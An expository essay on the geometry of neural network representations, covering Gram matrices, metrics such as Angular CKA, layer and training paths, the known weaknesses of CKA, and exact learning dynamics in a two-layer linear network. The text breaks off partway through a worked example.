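# Neural networks as paths through representation space: what the geometry of learning shows about learned features

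## How a network's internal states become points on a path

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result, called its activation. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones, such as the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Nobody decides in advance what the units in the middle layers will respond to. After training, some of them respond to recognisable properties of the input, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. Researchers call these properties features.

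Most work on learned features examines a finished network. A smaller body of work treats a network's internal state as a point in a space and follows the path it takes, either from layer to layer or during training. This requires an exact definition of an internal state and a way to measure the distance between two states. How researchers choose to define these affects what they can learn from the path.

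### From activations to a Gram matrix

Suppose a researcher feeds a fixed set of m inputs to a network and records the activations of one layer with n units in a table with m rows and n columns, the activation matrix X. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a layer's representation as this matrix. The inputs must stay the same so that the rows of different matrices correspond. One can also picture each row as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a representation is a cloud of m points.

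The left half of the table gives example activations of a two-unit layer for three photographs. The right half gives the same three points after a rotation of about 53 degrees around the origin.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Truck | 0 | 15 | −12 | 9 |

The Gram matrix contains the inner products between all pairs of rows. The entry for cat and dog is the product of their activations on each unit, summed over the units: 5 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 50.

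| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Dog | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 225 |

In matrix notation this is $G = XX^\top$. $G$ is $m \times m$ regardless of how many units the layer has, so it can be used to compare layers of different widths. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) interpret each entry as the similarity between the network's representations of two inputs, and they compare representations using these similarities instead of the units.

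The rotated activations give the same Gram matrix. The cat–dog entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, the cat–truck entry is 3 × (−12) + 4 × 9 = 0, and the other entries also match. Any rotation preserves the Gram matrix because it multiplies X by a matrix Q with $QQ^\top = I$, so $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$.

Before the rotation, unit 1 responded only to animals and unit 2 only to the truck. Afterwards, both units respond to all three photographs, and neither has an obvious meaning. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, make this point about neurons in the brain. The responses of individual neurons determine the geometry of the point cloud, but different sets of responses can produce the same geometry. This is because each neuron's responses are the projection of the cloud onto one axis, and many sets of axes fit the same cloud. From the geometry,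 a researcher can still work out how well a decoder could separate animals from trucks (provided the noise is equal in all directions), but not whether the separation depends on one unit or a thousand.

(Many real networks use units that replace negative sums by zero. Such units could never produce the −12, so the geometry permits rotations that a given layer could not carry out.)

### What a distance should ignore

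The obvious way to measure the distance between two activation matrices is to subtract one from the other, square the entries, add them up and take the root. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, explain why this fails. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If someone renumbers them, the layer is the same in every respect that matters, yet the subtraction gives a large distance. In two separately trained networks, unit 17 of one has no counterpart in the other at all. A usable distance therefore has to count some differences as no difference, a property known as invariance. Klabunde and colleagues find six groups of changes that the literature commonly ignores:

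| Change to the activation matrix | Angles between inputs, seen from the origin | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | kept | kept |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | kept | all multiplied by that number |
| Shift: adding a constant to each unit | generally altered | kept |
| Any invertible linear map | generally altered | generally altered |
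| Any invertible linear map plus a shift | generally altered | generally altered |

Choosing a distance that ignores rotation means assuming that only the relations between inputs matter, not which units carry them. This is reasonable for two networks with unrelated units, but Klabunde and colleagues describe a case where it is wrong. Some word representations are built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating such a representation would destroy the meaning of its axes, yet the distance between the original and rotated versions would be zero.

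Shifts, however, do change the plain Gram matrix. Adding 1 to all of unit 1's activations in the example raises the entry for cat and truck from 0 to 6, although the distances between the photographs stay the same. Researchers usually remove the shift by subtracting each unit's average first, but this changes the entry for dog and truck from 0 to −75, so two inputs that looked unrelated now look opposed. Ignoring overall scale also has a drawback, since the measured path then doesn't show activations growing uniformly during training.

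The sharpest disagreement has been over whether a similarity index should ignore invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer could undo any such map by adjusting its weights, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against. First, they prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank activation matrix into any other, so an index that ignores these maps gives all such representations the same score. Layers that wide are common. Second, training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, while rotating the inputs doesn't change the course of learning in the linear case. They conclude that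 an index should ignore only rotation and overall scale. I find the theorem a strong objection, at least for wide layers and small test sets.

There are two common ways to build an invariance in. One is to replace the activation matrix by a summary that the unwanted change cannot affect, as the Gram matrix does for rotations. The other is to line the two representations up as well as possible and measure what remains:

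$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert ,$$

where Q runs over all the allowed changes, for example all rotations. Williams and colleagues prove that this gives a proper distance if the allowed changes form a group (one can combine them and undo them) and each leaves lengths as they were.

The case for ignoring rotation is weaker within a single training run, because unit 17 at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) is the same unit at the next. Krishnagopal (2026) uses this fact in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, which represents each checkpoint as a table of how the units vary together, with one row and one column per unit. The paper compares checkpoints using Bures distance, a standard measure between tables of this type. Rotation leaves this distance unchanged only when both checkpoints undergo the same rotation. In the example, unit 1 carries 25 percent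 of the total variation before the rotation and 93 percent after it, so the Bures distance would be greater than zero, while a distance between Gram matrices would be zero. The choice between the two distances depends on whether the loss of the animal unit should count as a change.

### Metrics, shortest paths and lengths

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets three conditions. The distance is zero exactly when the two states are equivalent, and positive otherwise. It is symmetric, so d(X, Y) = d(Y, X). And it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a stop at a third state Z never makes the journey shorter:

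$$d(X, Y) \le d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).$$

Several familiar scores fail one of these tests. The quality of a linear regression from one representation to another is not symmetric, because it depends on which representation is the target. Williams and colleagues note that the usual measures based on canonical correlation, representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment (CKA, a normalised comparison of two centred Gram matrices) are symmetric but violate the triangle inequality. Some of them become metrics with a small change. For example, taking the arccosine of CKA gives an angle, called Angular CKA, that is a metric.

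A distance used to measure paths must satisfy the triangle inequality. Otherwise, a path could be shorter than the distance between its endpoints. Squared distance has this problem. If a point moves along a line from 0 to 1 to 2, each step has squared length 1, so the path has length 2, which is half the squared distance of 4 between its endpoints.

A metric can pass all three tests and still be useless for this purpose. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, give the example of a metric that is 0 between equivalent states and 1 between all others. Under this metric, a run in which every checkpoint differs from the last would have length 99 with 100 checkpoints and 999 with 1,000, although its two ends would be 1 apart in both cases. They therefore add a fourth condition, rectifiability, which requires the distance between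 two points to equal the length of the shortest route between them or, if no route is shortest, the limit that ever shorter routes approach.

Under that condition, we can define a geodesic, the shortest path between two points under a given metric. On a flat plane it is a straight line, and on a sphere it is an arc of a great circle. Lange and colleagues stress that the geodesic depends on the metric. A network's path may look like a detour under one metric but be almost straight under another, so a path is a detour only relative to a stated metric.

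For a sequence of states $X_0, X_1, \ldots, X_K$, the path length L and the end-to-end displacement D are

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} d(X_k, X_{k+1}), \qquad D = d(X_0, X_K).$$

If a representation moves 3 units in one direction and then 4 at a right angle to it, the length of its path, L, is 7 and the straight-line distance between its start and end points, D, is 5. L is never smaller than D, by the triangle inequality. The ratio L/D, called tortuosity, is 1 for a straight path and grows as the path becomes less direct.

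The measured length also depends on how often the network is saved. Without the middle state in the example, the path has length 5 and looks straight. Dropping a checkpoint can only shorten a path or leave its length unchanged, and when checkpoints are very frequent, the length includes small fluctuations in training. Krishnagopal therefore repeats every claim about path length with some of the checkpoints left out.

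### Layers, training steps and single inputs

Writers use "path" and "trajectory" for several things. A layer path consists of the representations at successive layers of one network with fixed weights. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to examine the hypothesis that each layer rearranges information to reduce the distance to the desired output. A training path consists of one layer's representations, or the network's outputs, at successive checkpoints as the weights change. Krishnagopal studies training paths because comparing only the finished networks would miss differences in how they learned. Two networks can reach similar performance, or even similar final representations, while one refines its features gradually and the other builds some up and discards them along the way.

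A single input also follows a path through the layers, which is easy to confuse with a layer path. Each point on it is one activation vector, not a table of responses to many inputs. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, follow single prompts through three small language models. They average the activations over the words of a prompt, add up the straight-line distances between successive layers, and measure the angle by which the path turns at each layer. Multi-step reasoning and analogy prompts gave average turns of 0.71 to 0.83 radians, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that varied only in wording. With 30 prompts in each family, the contrast is suggestive, but the families differ in more than how much reasoning they require. In an experiment described in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), researchers displaced the activations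 partway along this kind of path. After displacements in the middle layers, the activations tended to return towards their usual path, but after displacements in early layers they often ended far from it. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) uses "trajectory" differently, for the state of one layer followed from one generated word fragment to the next, for up to 15,000 fragments.

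Lange and colleagues distinguish the distance between two inputs within a layer from the distance between two layers, measured over all the inputs together. Layer paths and training paths use the second kind of distance. The cases in the following sections involve both, but mainly training paths.

### Weights, representations and predictions

One can follow a training run in three spaces. In weight space, each point is the full list of the network's weights. This is the most complete description, but distances in it can be very misleading. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. The simplest is reordering the hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights. A network with one hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, so millions of separate points generally represent the same function.

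Another such change is continuous. If a unit passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 computes the same thing as one with weights 20 and 0.3, even though the weights are far apart. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that local analysis should use weight space with these symmetries divided out, so that all weight settings related by a symmetry count as one point.

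In prediction space, a point consists of the network's output probabilities on every input. Each output column has the same meaning in every network trained on the same list of classes, so if the third column stands for "truck" in one network, it does in all of them. Klabunde and colleagues observe that comparisons of outputs therefore generally need no invariance, and that adding one would be harmful. For example, a measure that ignored column order would treat a network certain of "cat" as identical to one certain of "truck".

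Training runs can look different depending on whether distance is measured between weights or between outputs. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) trained one architecture from three random starting points and plotted the runs both ways. By distance between weights, the runs began far apart and moved further apart. By distance between outputs, they began at about the same place, followed the same course for a while, and separated late in training. All three fitted the training data perfectly and reached about 50 percent accuracy on new data.

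Representation space lies between weight space and prediction space. Reordering the units does not change the Gram matrix, so it does not register as movement. Rescaling still does, because the unit with incoming weight 20 has activations ten times as large as before, which changes the Gram matrix but not the output. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. Movement in representation space therefore does not always mean that the network's outputs have changed.

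Suppose a training path turns sharply at its fortieth checkpoint. The layer may have acquired a unit or direction that responds to animals, or its geometry may have changed in a way that cannot be identified from the path alone. The turn may also result from the choice of distance measure or the spacing of the checkpoints, and correspond to nothing the network learned. The question for each case is whether the evidence shows what a feature means, only that something changed, or neither.

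## Layers as a path from image to label

In a 2022 preprint, Lange and colleagues tested whether each layer of an image classifier brings the image closer to its label. They treated the pixels and the labels, like the layers, as points in representation space. Both form activation matrices with one row per image. The label matrix has one column per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. An efficient network would stay close to the geodesic between the pixels and the labels.

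Trained networks approached the labels, but they strayed far from the geodesic and turned at almost a right angle after nearly every step. The interpretation of this result depends on how distance is defined.

### Angular CKA as an arc on a sphere

Most of the results use Angular CKA, the metric version of CKA that Williams and colleagues proposed. Its formula follows from treating a Gram matrix as one long list of numbers. With m inputs, a layer's centred Gram matrix holds m² numbers, which is one point in a space with m² axes. Now divide every number by the root of the sum of their squares. The point then lies at distance 1 from the origin, and so does the point for every other layer, so all representations lie on the surface of one sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, the length of the arc between two points equals the angle between them in radians, and the cosine of that angle is the inner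 product of the two lists. Hence

$$\tilde G_X = \frac{H G_X H}{\lVert H G_X H \rVert}, \qquad d(X, Y) = \arccos \langle \tilde G_X, \tilde G_Y \rangle .$$

Here $G_X = XX^\top$, the matrix $H = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the averages, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The quantity inside the arccosine is ordinary CKA.

For the cat, dog and truck of the earlier example, the centred Gram matrix is

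| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25 | 25 | −50 |
| Dog | 25 | 50 | −75 |
| Truck | −50 | −75 | 125 |

If the task is only to tell animals from vehicles, the layer is 10 degrees (0.17 radians) from the label matrix. If the task is to tell the cat, the dog and the truck apart, the same layer is 42 degrees (0.73 radians) away, because it places the cat and the dog close together and the truck far off. Distances between representations, including those below, can't exceed 90 degrees, because the inner product of two centred Gram matrices is never negative.

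If Ω is the angle between the two ends of a geodesic on this sphere, the point a fraction t of the way along is

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, \tilde G_X + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, \tilde G_Y .$$

Every point on the geodesic is therefore a mixture of the two Gram matrices. Because inner products add up over units, a layer has exactly such a mixture as its Gram matrix if one group of its units holds a scaled-down copy of the pixels and another group holds a scaled-down copy of the labels. To follow the geodesic from pixels to labels, a network would have to shrink the first copy while growing the second, and the second would already have to give every label correctly, though at a small scale, after the first step. No early layer can do that for a hard task, so the network's path should deviate from the geodesic.

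### Step length, turns, progress and deviation

The length of a step is the distance between the representations before and after it. Many of the networks were ResNets, which consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. Lange and colleagues count each of these blocks as one step.

To measure a turn, they draw two arrows from a layer along the surface of the sphere, one back to the previous layer and one forward to the next. The unit arrow from X towards Y is

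$$W_{XY} = \frac{\tilde G_Y - \tilde G_X \cos \Omega}{\lVert \tilde G_Y - \tilde G_X \cos \Omega \rVert},$$

and the angle at Y, between the arrow back to X and the arrow on to Z, has the cosine $\langle W_{YX}, W_{YZ} \rangle$. An angle of 180 degrees means the path runs straight on, 90 degrees is a right-angled turn, and 0 means the path doubles back. Each arrow is itself a table of changes, with an entry for how much more or less alike each pair of images becomes. Two steps at right angles have uncorrelated tables: the pairs that one block draws together are no more likely than others to be the pairs that the next block draws together.

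Each step from one layer to the next can be described by its progress and deviation, both measured using the geodesic from the current layer to the labels. Progress is the distance from the current layer to the point on the geodesic closest to the next layer, and deviation is the distance from that point to the next layer. In all the types of network tested, a block that made 0.1 radians of progress typically deviated by about 0.3 radians. The sphere is nearly flat over such short distances, so the whole step is about 0.32 radians long and points about 72 degrees away from the direction of the labels.

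### What the networks did

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the 2023 workshop paper, Lange and colleagues trained ResNets of various depths and widths and several VGG networks, which lack the ResNets' shortcut from a block's input to its output. They trained each model from five random seeds and recorded its responses to 1,000 randomly chosen test images. To draw the paths, they computed the distances between all layers of all models, placed the layers on a 20-dimensional sphere in a way that approximately preserved these distances, and plotted the two main directions of variation.

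On these plots, the architectures follow nearly the same path. One axis runs from pixels to labels, and the other shows the paths moving away from the geodesic and back. In the preprint, Lange and colleagues also plotted the layers of ResNets of different depths by relative position. These paths coincided too, so the middle of a shallow network matched the middle of a deep one. VGG networks did not line up in this way.

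Such agreement might be due to the photographs, or might appear in any network, whatever its task. To check, the group trained similar models on another set of photographs, TinyImageNet, and passed the CIFAR-10 test images through both sets of models. The paths started out together but ended in visibly different places, which fits the idea that the first few layers do work common to both tasks. This is good evidence that a network's path depends on what it learned, but weaker evidence that different architectures compute the same thing along the way. All the paths begin at the same pixels, and accurate classifiers must finish near the same labels, so the paths can differ only in the middle, where the evidence for agreement is mainly plots.

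The preprint also tracked a single 14-layer ResNet through training, measuring it every ten batches during the first pass through the data and once more after 20 passes. Before training, successive layers moved away from the pixels but came no closer to the labels. Within a few measurements, they began to move closer to the labels. Steps aimed at the labels emerged later in training, and only in the later layers.

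Training made the steps between layers longer on average, especially in shallow networks. Growing activations cannot explain this, because the metric ignores overall scale. Steps were shorter in deeper networks, roughly in proportion to depth, except for a few long steps that were about the same size in every model. At equal depth, wider ResNets had more direct paths.

The turns surprised the group most, because they had expected training to straighten the path. The training objective ought to push every layer towards the labels. Instead, the angles in the 14-layer network began slightly above 90 degrees and settled towards 90, and the turns in wide, shallow networks became sharper. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always at right angles, but this doesn't explain why the paths were straighter before training. The result is also hard to reconcile with an earlier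 proposal by Chan and colleagues that successive blocks act like small steps of one optimisation, which should all go in the same general direction.

Another metric gave the same broad picture. The Angular Shape Metric compares the clouds of activations themselves instead of their Gram matrices. Lange and colleagues centre each activation matrix, keep the 100 directions with the most variation, scale the result to length 1 and rotate one cloud Ŷ to fit the other, X̂, as closely as possible:

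$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \arccos \langle \hat X, \hat Y Q \rangle ,$$

where Q runs over all rotations. The paths were roundabout and jagged under this distance too.

### Three explanations for the detours

One explanation is that the networks do take short paths, but under a metric that nobody has tried. Another is that they are inefficient. Both metrics are differentiable, so one could add a penalty on path length to training and see whether the network gets better or worse, an experiment Lange and colleagues leave for later. (Inefficient routes are not peculiar to layers: image classifiers followed through training in prediction space also stray from the geodesic.)

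The remaining explanation, which the group considers at least partly true, is that the architecture rules out the direct route. With 1,000 images, the sphere has 499,499 dimensions. A block usually has fewer weights than that, so in one step it can reach only a small part of the nearby sphere. Wide networks deviate less, which fits this explanation. The shape of the geodesic fits it too, because following it would require correct labels from the start.

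The group wanted pixels to be far from labels because the function between them is complex. But Angular CKA and the shape metric measure how much the relations between images change, and Lange and colleagues concede that these measures may not reflect how hard the change is to compute. A long path may therefore involve only easy computation, and a detour may still do useful work. A distance that did reflect difficulty would probably not be a metric, because a metric must give the same distance in both directions, and a function can be much easier to compute than its inverse.

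### A shortest path that includes a detour

A cost based on weights leads to a different idea of the shortest path. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, studies networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all the weight settings that compute a function f with L layers, the penalty favours the cheapest, whose cost is

$$R(f; L) = \min_{\theta : f_\theta = f} \lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

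The hidden layers then form a path from input to output that minimises the total squared size of the weights across all steps.

A layer adds to this penalty even when it passes on a representation unchanged. If the representation has k dimensions, the layer's weight matrix must keep k directions at full length, so the squares of its entries add up to about k. Carrying 20 dimensions through 50 layers gives a total penalty of about 50 × 20 = 1,000. If the network can compress the same information into 5 dimensions, the total is about 250, plus an amount for compressing at the start and expanding at the end that does not grow with depth. In a deep enough network, the path with the lowest penalty therefore drops quickly to few dimensions, stays there for most of the layers, and expands again just before the output.

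Jacot makes this precise by expanding the cost for large L:

$$R(f; L) = L\, R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f) + O(1/L).$$

The leading term $R^{(0)}$ counts dimensions. He conjectures that it equals the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the function can pass. The next term, $R^{(1)}$, grows when the function strongly stretches or bends its inputs, so it discourages compressing the data into too few dimensions. In principle, a function can map any finite set of training points onto a single line and still recover the right outputs, but only if it is highly irregular.

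He also proves that this structure appears in networks whose weights are close to the minimum. If the function has rank k, almost every weight matrix has k singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) near 1, while the rest shrink towards zero as depth increases. Almost every hidden representation is also approximately k-dimensional, but proving this requires a further condition, which a large learning rate enforces. A counterexample in the paper shows that the representations can diverge without this condition.

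Jacot calls these paths representation geodesics, but they are not geodesics of any metric like Angular CKA. As fully connected networks get deeper, the squeeze takes up a shrinking share of the layers, and the limiting path has a jump. A local metric, which adds up length from tiny steps, cannot describe such a path. This complicates the idea of an untried metric, because the natural quantity to minimize may not come from a metric.

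In ResNets the path can be continuous, and the conflict between a direct path and a low-dimensional one is easier to see. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, analyse "leaky" ResNets, in which each layer keeps only part of its input. They split the quantity being minimised into a kinetic energy, which is low when the representation changes slowly along a straight line, and a cost of identity, which is low when the representation has few dimensions. As depth grows, the second outweighs the first, and the path that minimises the total takes a large detour through low-dimensional representations. In one experiment with 50-layer leaky ResNets, trained on a function that passes from 20 dimensions through 5 and back to 20, the cost of identity approached 5 in the middle layers.

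This could plausibly explain the detours of the CIFAR-10 networks, but no one has shown that it does. An ordinary ResNet has no leak, but Jacot and Kaiser show that it is equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs, and that its effective depth should rise slowly as a classifier's outputs grow during training. It is unclear how far this takes a standard ResNet into the deep regime. The theory also predicts rapid movement near both ends of the network and little in between, whereas progress in the ResNets of Lange and colleagues is fairly even across layers.

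In another experiment, which bears more directly on features, Jacot trained a 25-layer network to predict how the error of a simple learning process would fall over time from its high-dimensional starting point. By construction, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. Rotating the starting point around the axis doesn't change the answer. The trained network's middle weight matrices had two large singular values, as the theory predicts, and its second hidden layer responded nearly identically to starting points that differ only by such a rotation. Jacot could tell from the number of large singular values that the network had found two features, but he needed the equations of the task and a separate test of the rotation to learn what they were.

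### How far to trust the distance

Angular CKA inherits CKA's well-documented faults. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay low for changes that don't. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with the smallest. After deleting components, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive sentences from negative ones using what was left. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds.

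CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 percent of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance, which is closely related to the shape metric, crossed the threshold when they had deleted about 85 percent of the components and the probe's accuracy was 70 percent.

CKA multiplies squared variations, so the directions with the most variation dominate the result. Suppose a layer varies by 10 along one direction and by 1 along each of nine others, and the next layer removes the nine. The step between the two layers is 1.7 degrees by Angular CKA and 16.7 degrees by the Angular Shape Metric. If the nine directions held the difference between cats and dogs, the smaller figure would understate what the network had lost.

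Ding and colleagues then checked how well each distance tracks differences in performance across many BERT models. In the table, 1 means that a greater distance always goes with a greater difference in accuracy, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. PWCCA is a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis.

| What varies | Performance compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
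| Layer and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the layer varied, which is the comparison used to trace a path through layers. It did worse when the change was in the smaller directions, and none of the measures did well on the last two tests. These results are fairly reassuring about the broad course of the CIFAR-10 paths from layer to layer, but much less so about short steps.

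CKA can also register a large change where almost nothing has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a representation, make a copy, and shift some of the copy's points a distance c in one direction. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between original and copy tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar x_S \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D},$$

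where ρ is the share of points left in place (up to a half), $\bar x_S$ is their average position, and D is the effective number of dimensions. Centring makes it irrelevant whether one point moves away from the others or the others move away from it. With a single outlier among 1,000 images, the first factor is 1/999. If the outlier began at a typical distance from the centre and D is 25, CKA falls to about 0.005, an angle of 89.7 degrees. One image out of a thousand can thus produce a step of almost the greatest possible length.

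Such a shift need not affect the output. The next layer's output stays the same if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, and a whole class can shift while the same linear classifier still separates the classes by the same margin. Klabunde and colleagues recount that Davari's group could also alter several layers to obtain CKA values chosen in advance while the network's behaviour hardly changed. Other researchers have since proved that networks computing the same function can have different internal geometry. Outliers also arise without tampering. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced a block of apparently similar late layers in large networks to a few dominant images.

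Recent papers also question whether CKA is reliable when computed from a sample of units and inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) treats any recorded activation matrix as a sample from a larger one and finds that the usual CKA formula is heavily biased. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that CKA depends on the ratio of units to inputs and can indicate similarity where there is none. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and study a related metric that has one.

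This matters for the finding about width because a wider network has more units for the same 1,000 images, and a bias towards similarity could look like a more direct path. Lange and colleagues were partly aware of the problem. In the workshop paper, they dropped the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which reduces the bias from order 1/m to order 1/m² but still leaves every layer on a sphere. The effect of width also appears in the preprint, which uses the standard formula, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

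Another objection is that part of the agreement between architectures in the CIFAR-10 plots may come from the photographs, especially in the early layers, before the fork. Photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar in any network, trained or not. Cui and colleagues had found spuriously high CKA values even between two random networks, so *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses a corrected form of CKA.

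Researchers still use CKA despite these problems. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected data, defends it, arguing that slightly stretching the directions of a representation changes CKA only slightly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds CKA values harder to interpret than the results of stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another and tests whether the hybrid still works. CKA could also differ widely from the stitching result on images constructed to produce the same representation in the front network as the originals.

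*No Free Efficiency* (2026) measures CKA between the late layers of a network and takes high values as a sign that these layers refine the features little. It warns that high CKA does not mean one layer is a copy of the next. The same warning applies to every short step on a layer path, since a layer that only rotates its input adds a step of length zero.

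## A training path that can be solved exactly: the two-layer linear network

Lange and colleagues could only measure their classifiers' paths, using a distance that has known faults. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) calculates the whole training path of a much simpler network from the statistics of its training data.

The question came from psychology. Children generally learn to tell animals from plants before they can tell birds from fish, and long periods of little change give way to sudden reorganisation. Simulated neural networks had shown the same pattern, but no one had explained it mathematically.

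Saxe and colleagues chose a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. A weight matrix $W_1$ maps the input $x$ to the hidden units, and a second matrix $W_2$ maps the hidden units to the output, so $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the effect of adjusting either matrix depends on the current values in the other.

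### The modes of a small data set

In the paper's smallest example, the network receives the name of an item and must list its properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

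Each item has its own input unit, so this table is also the matrix Σ of correlations between inputs and outputs, apart from a constant factor. The singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of simple patterns called modes:

$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k\, p_k\, q_k^\top .$$

The vector $q_k$ places every item somewhere along one dimension, and $p_k$ gives the properties that go with that dimension. Both have length 1, and different modes are at right angles. The singular value $s_k$ measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The four items have four modes:

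| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

In the animal–plant mode, the property vector has entries of 0.58 for moving, 0.29 each for flying and swimming, 0 for growing, −0.29 each for bark and petals, and −0.58 for roots.

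### From the training rule to the mode equation

We can treat each mode separately if the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and the starting weights are aligned with the modes, so that each mode passes through its own hidden direction. A mode then depends on only two numbers: the weight a from its item pattern into the hidden layer, and the weight b from the hidden layer to its property pattern. The network reproduces the mode with strength u = ab, and the correct strength is s.

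Gradient descent on the squared error ½(s − ab)², with very small steps, gives

$$T\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad T\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where T is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. By the product rule, u changes at the rate

$$T\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u).$$

The last assumption is balance, a = b. In that case a² + b² = 2u, and

$$T\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

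While u is small, the factor s − u is nearly s, and u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/T. The singular value therefore works like an interest rate, and a strong mode pulls ahead of a weak one even if both start at the same strength. As u approaches s, the other factor shrinks and growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/T}} ,$$

with $u_0$ the starting strength. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had derived this curve five years earlier. A mode reaches half its final strength at

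$$t_{1/2} = \frac{T}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

Take two modes with singular values 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001.

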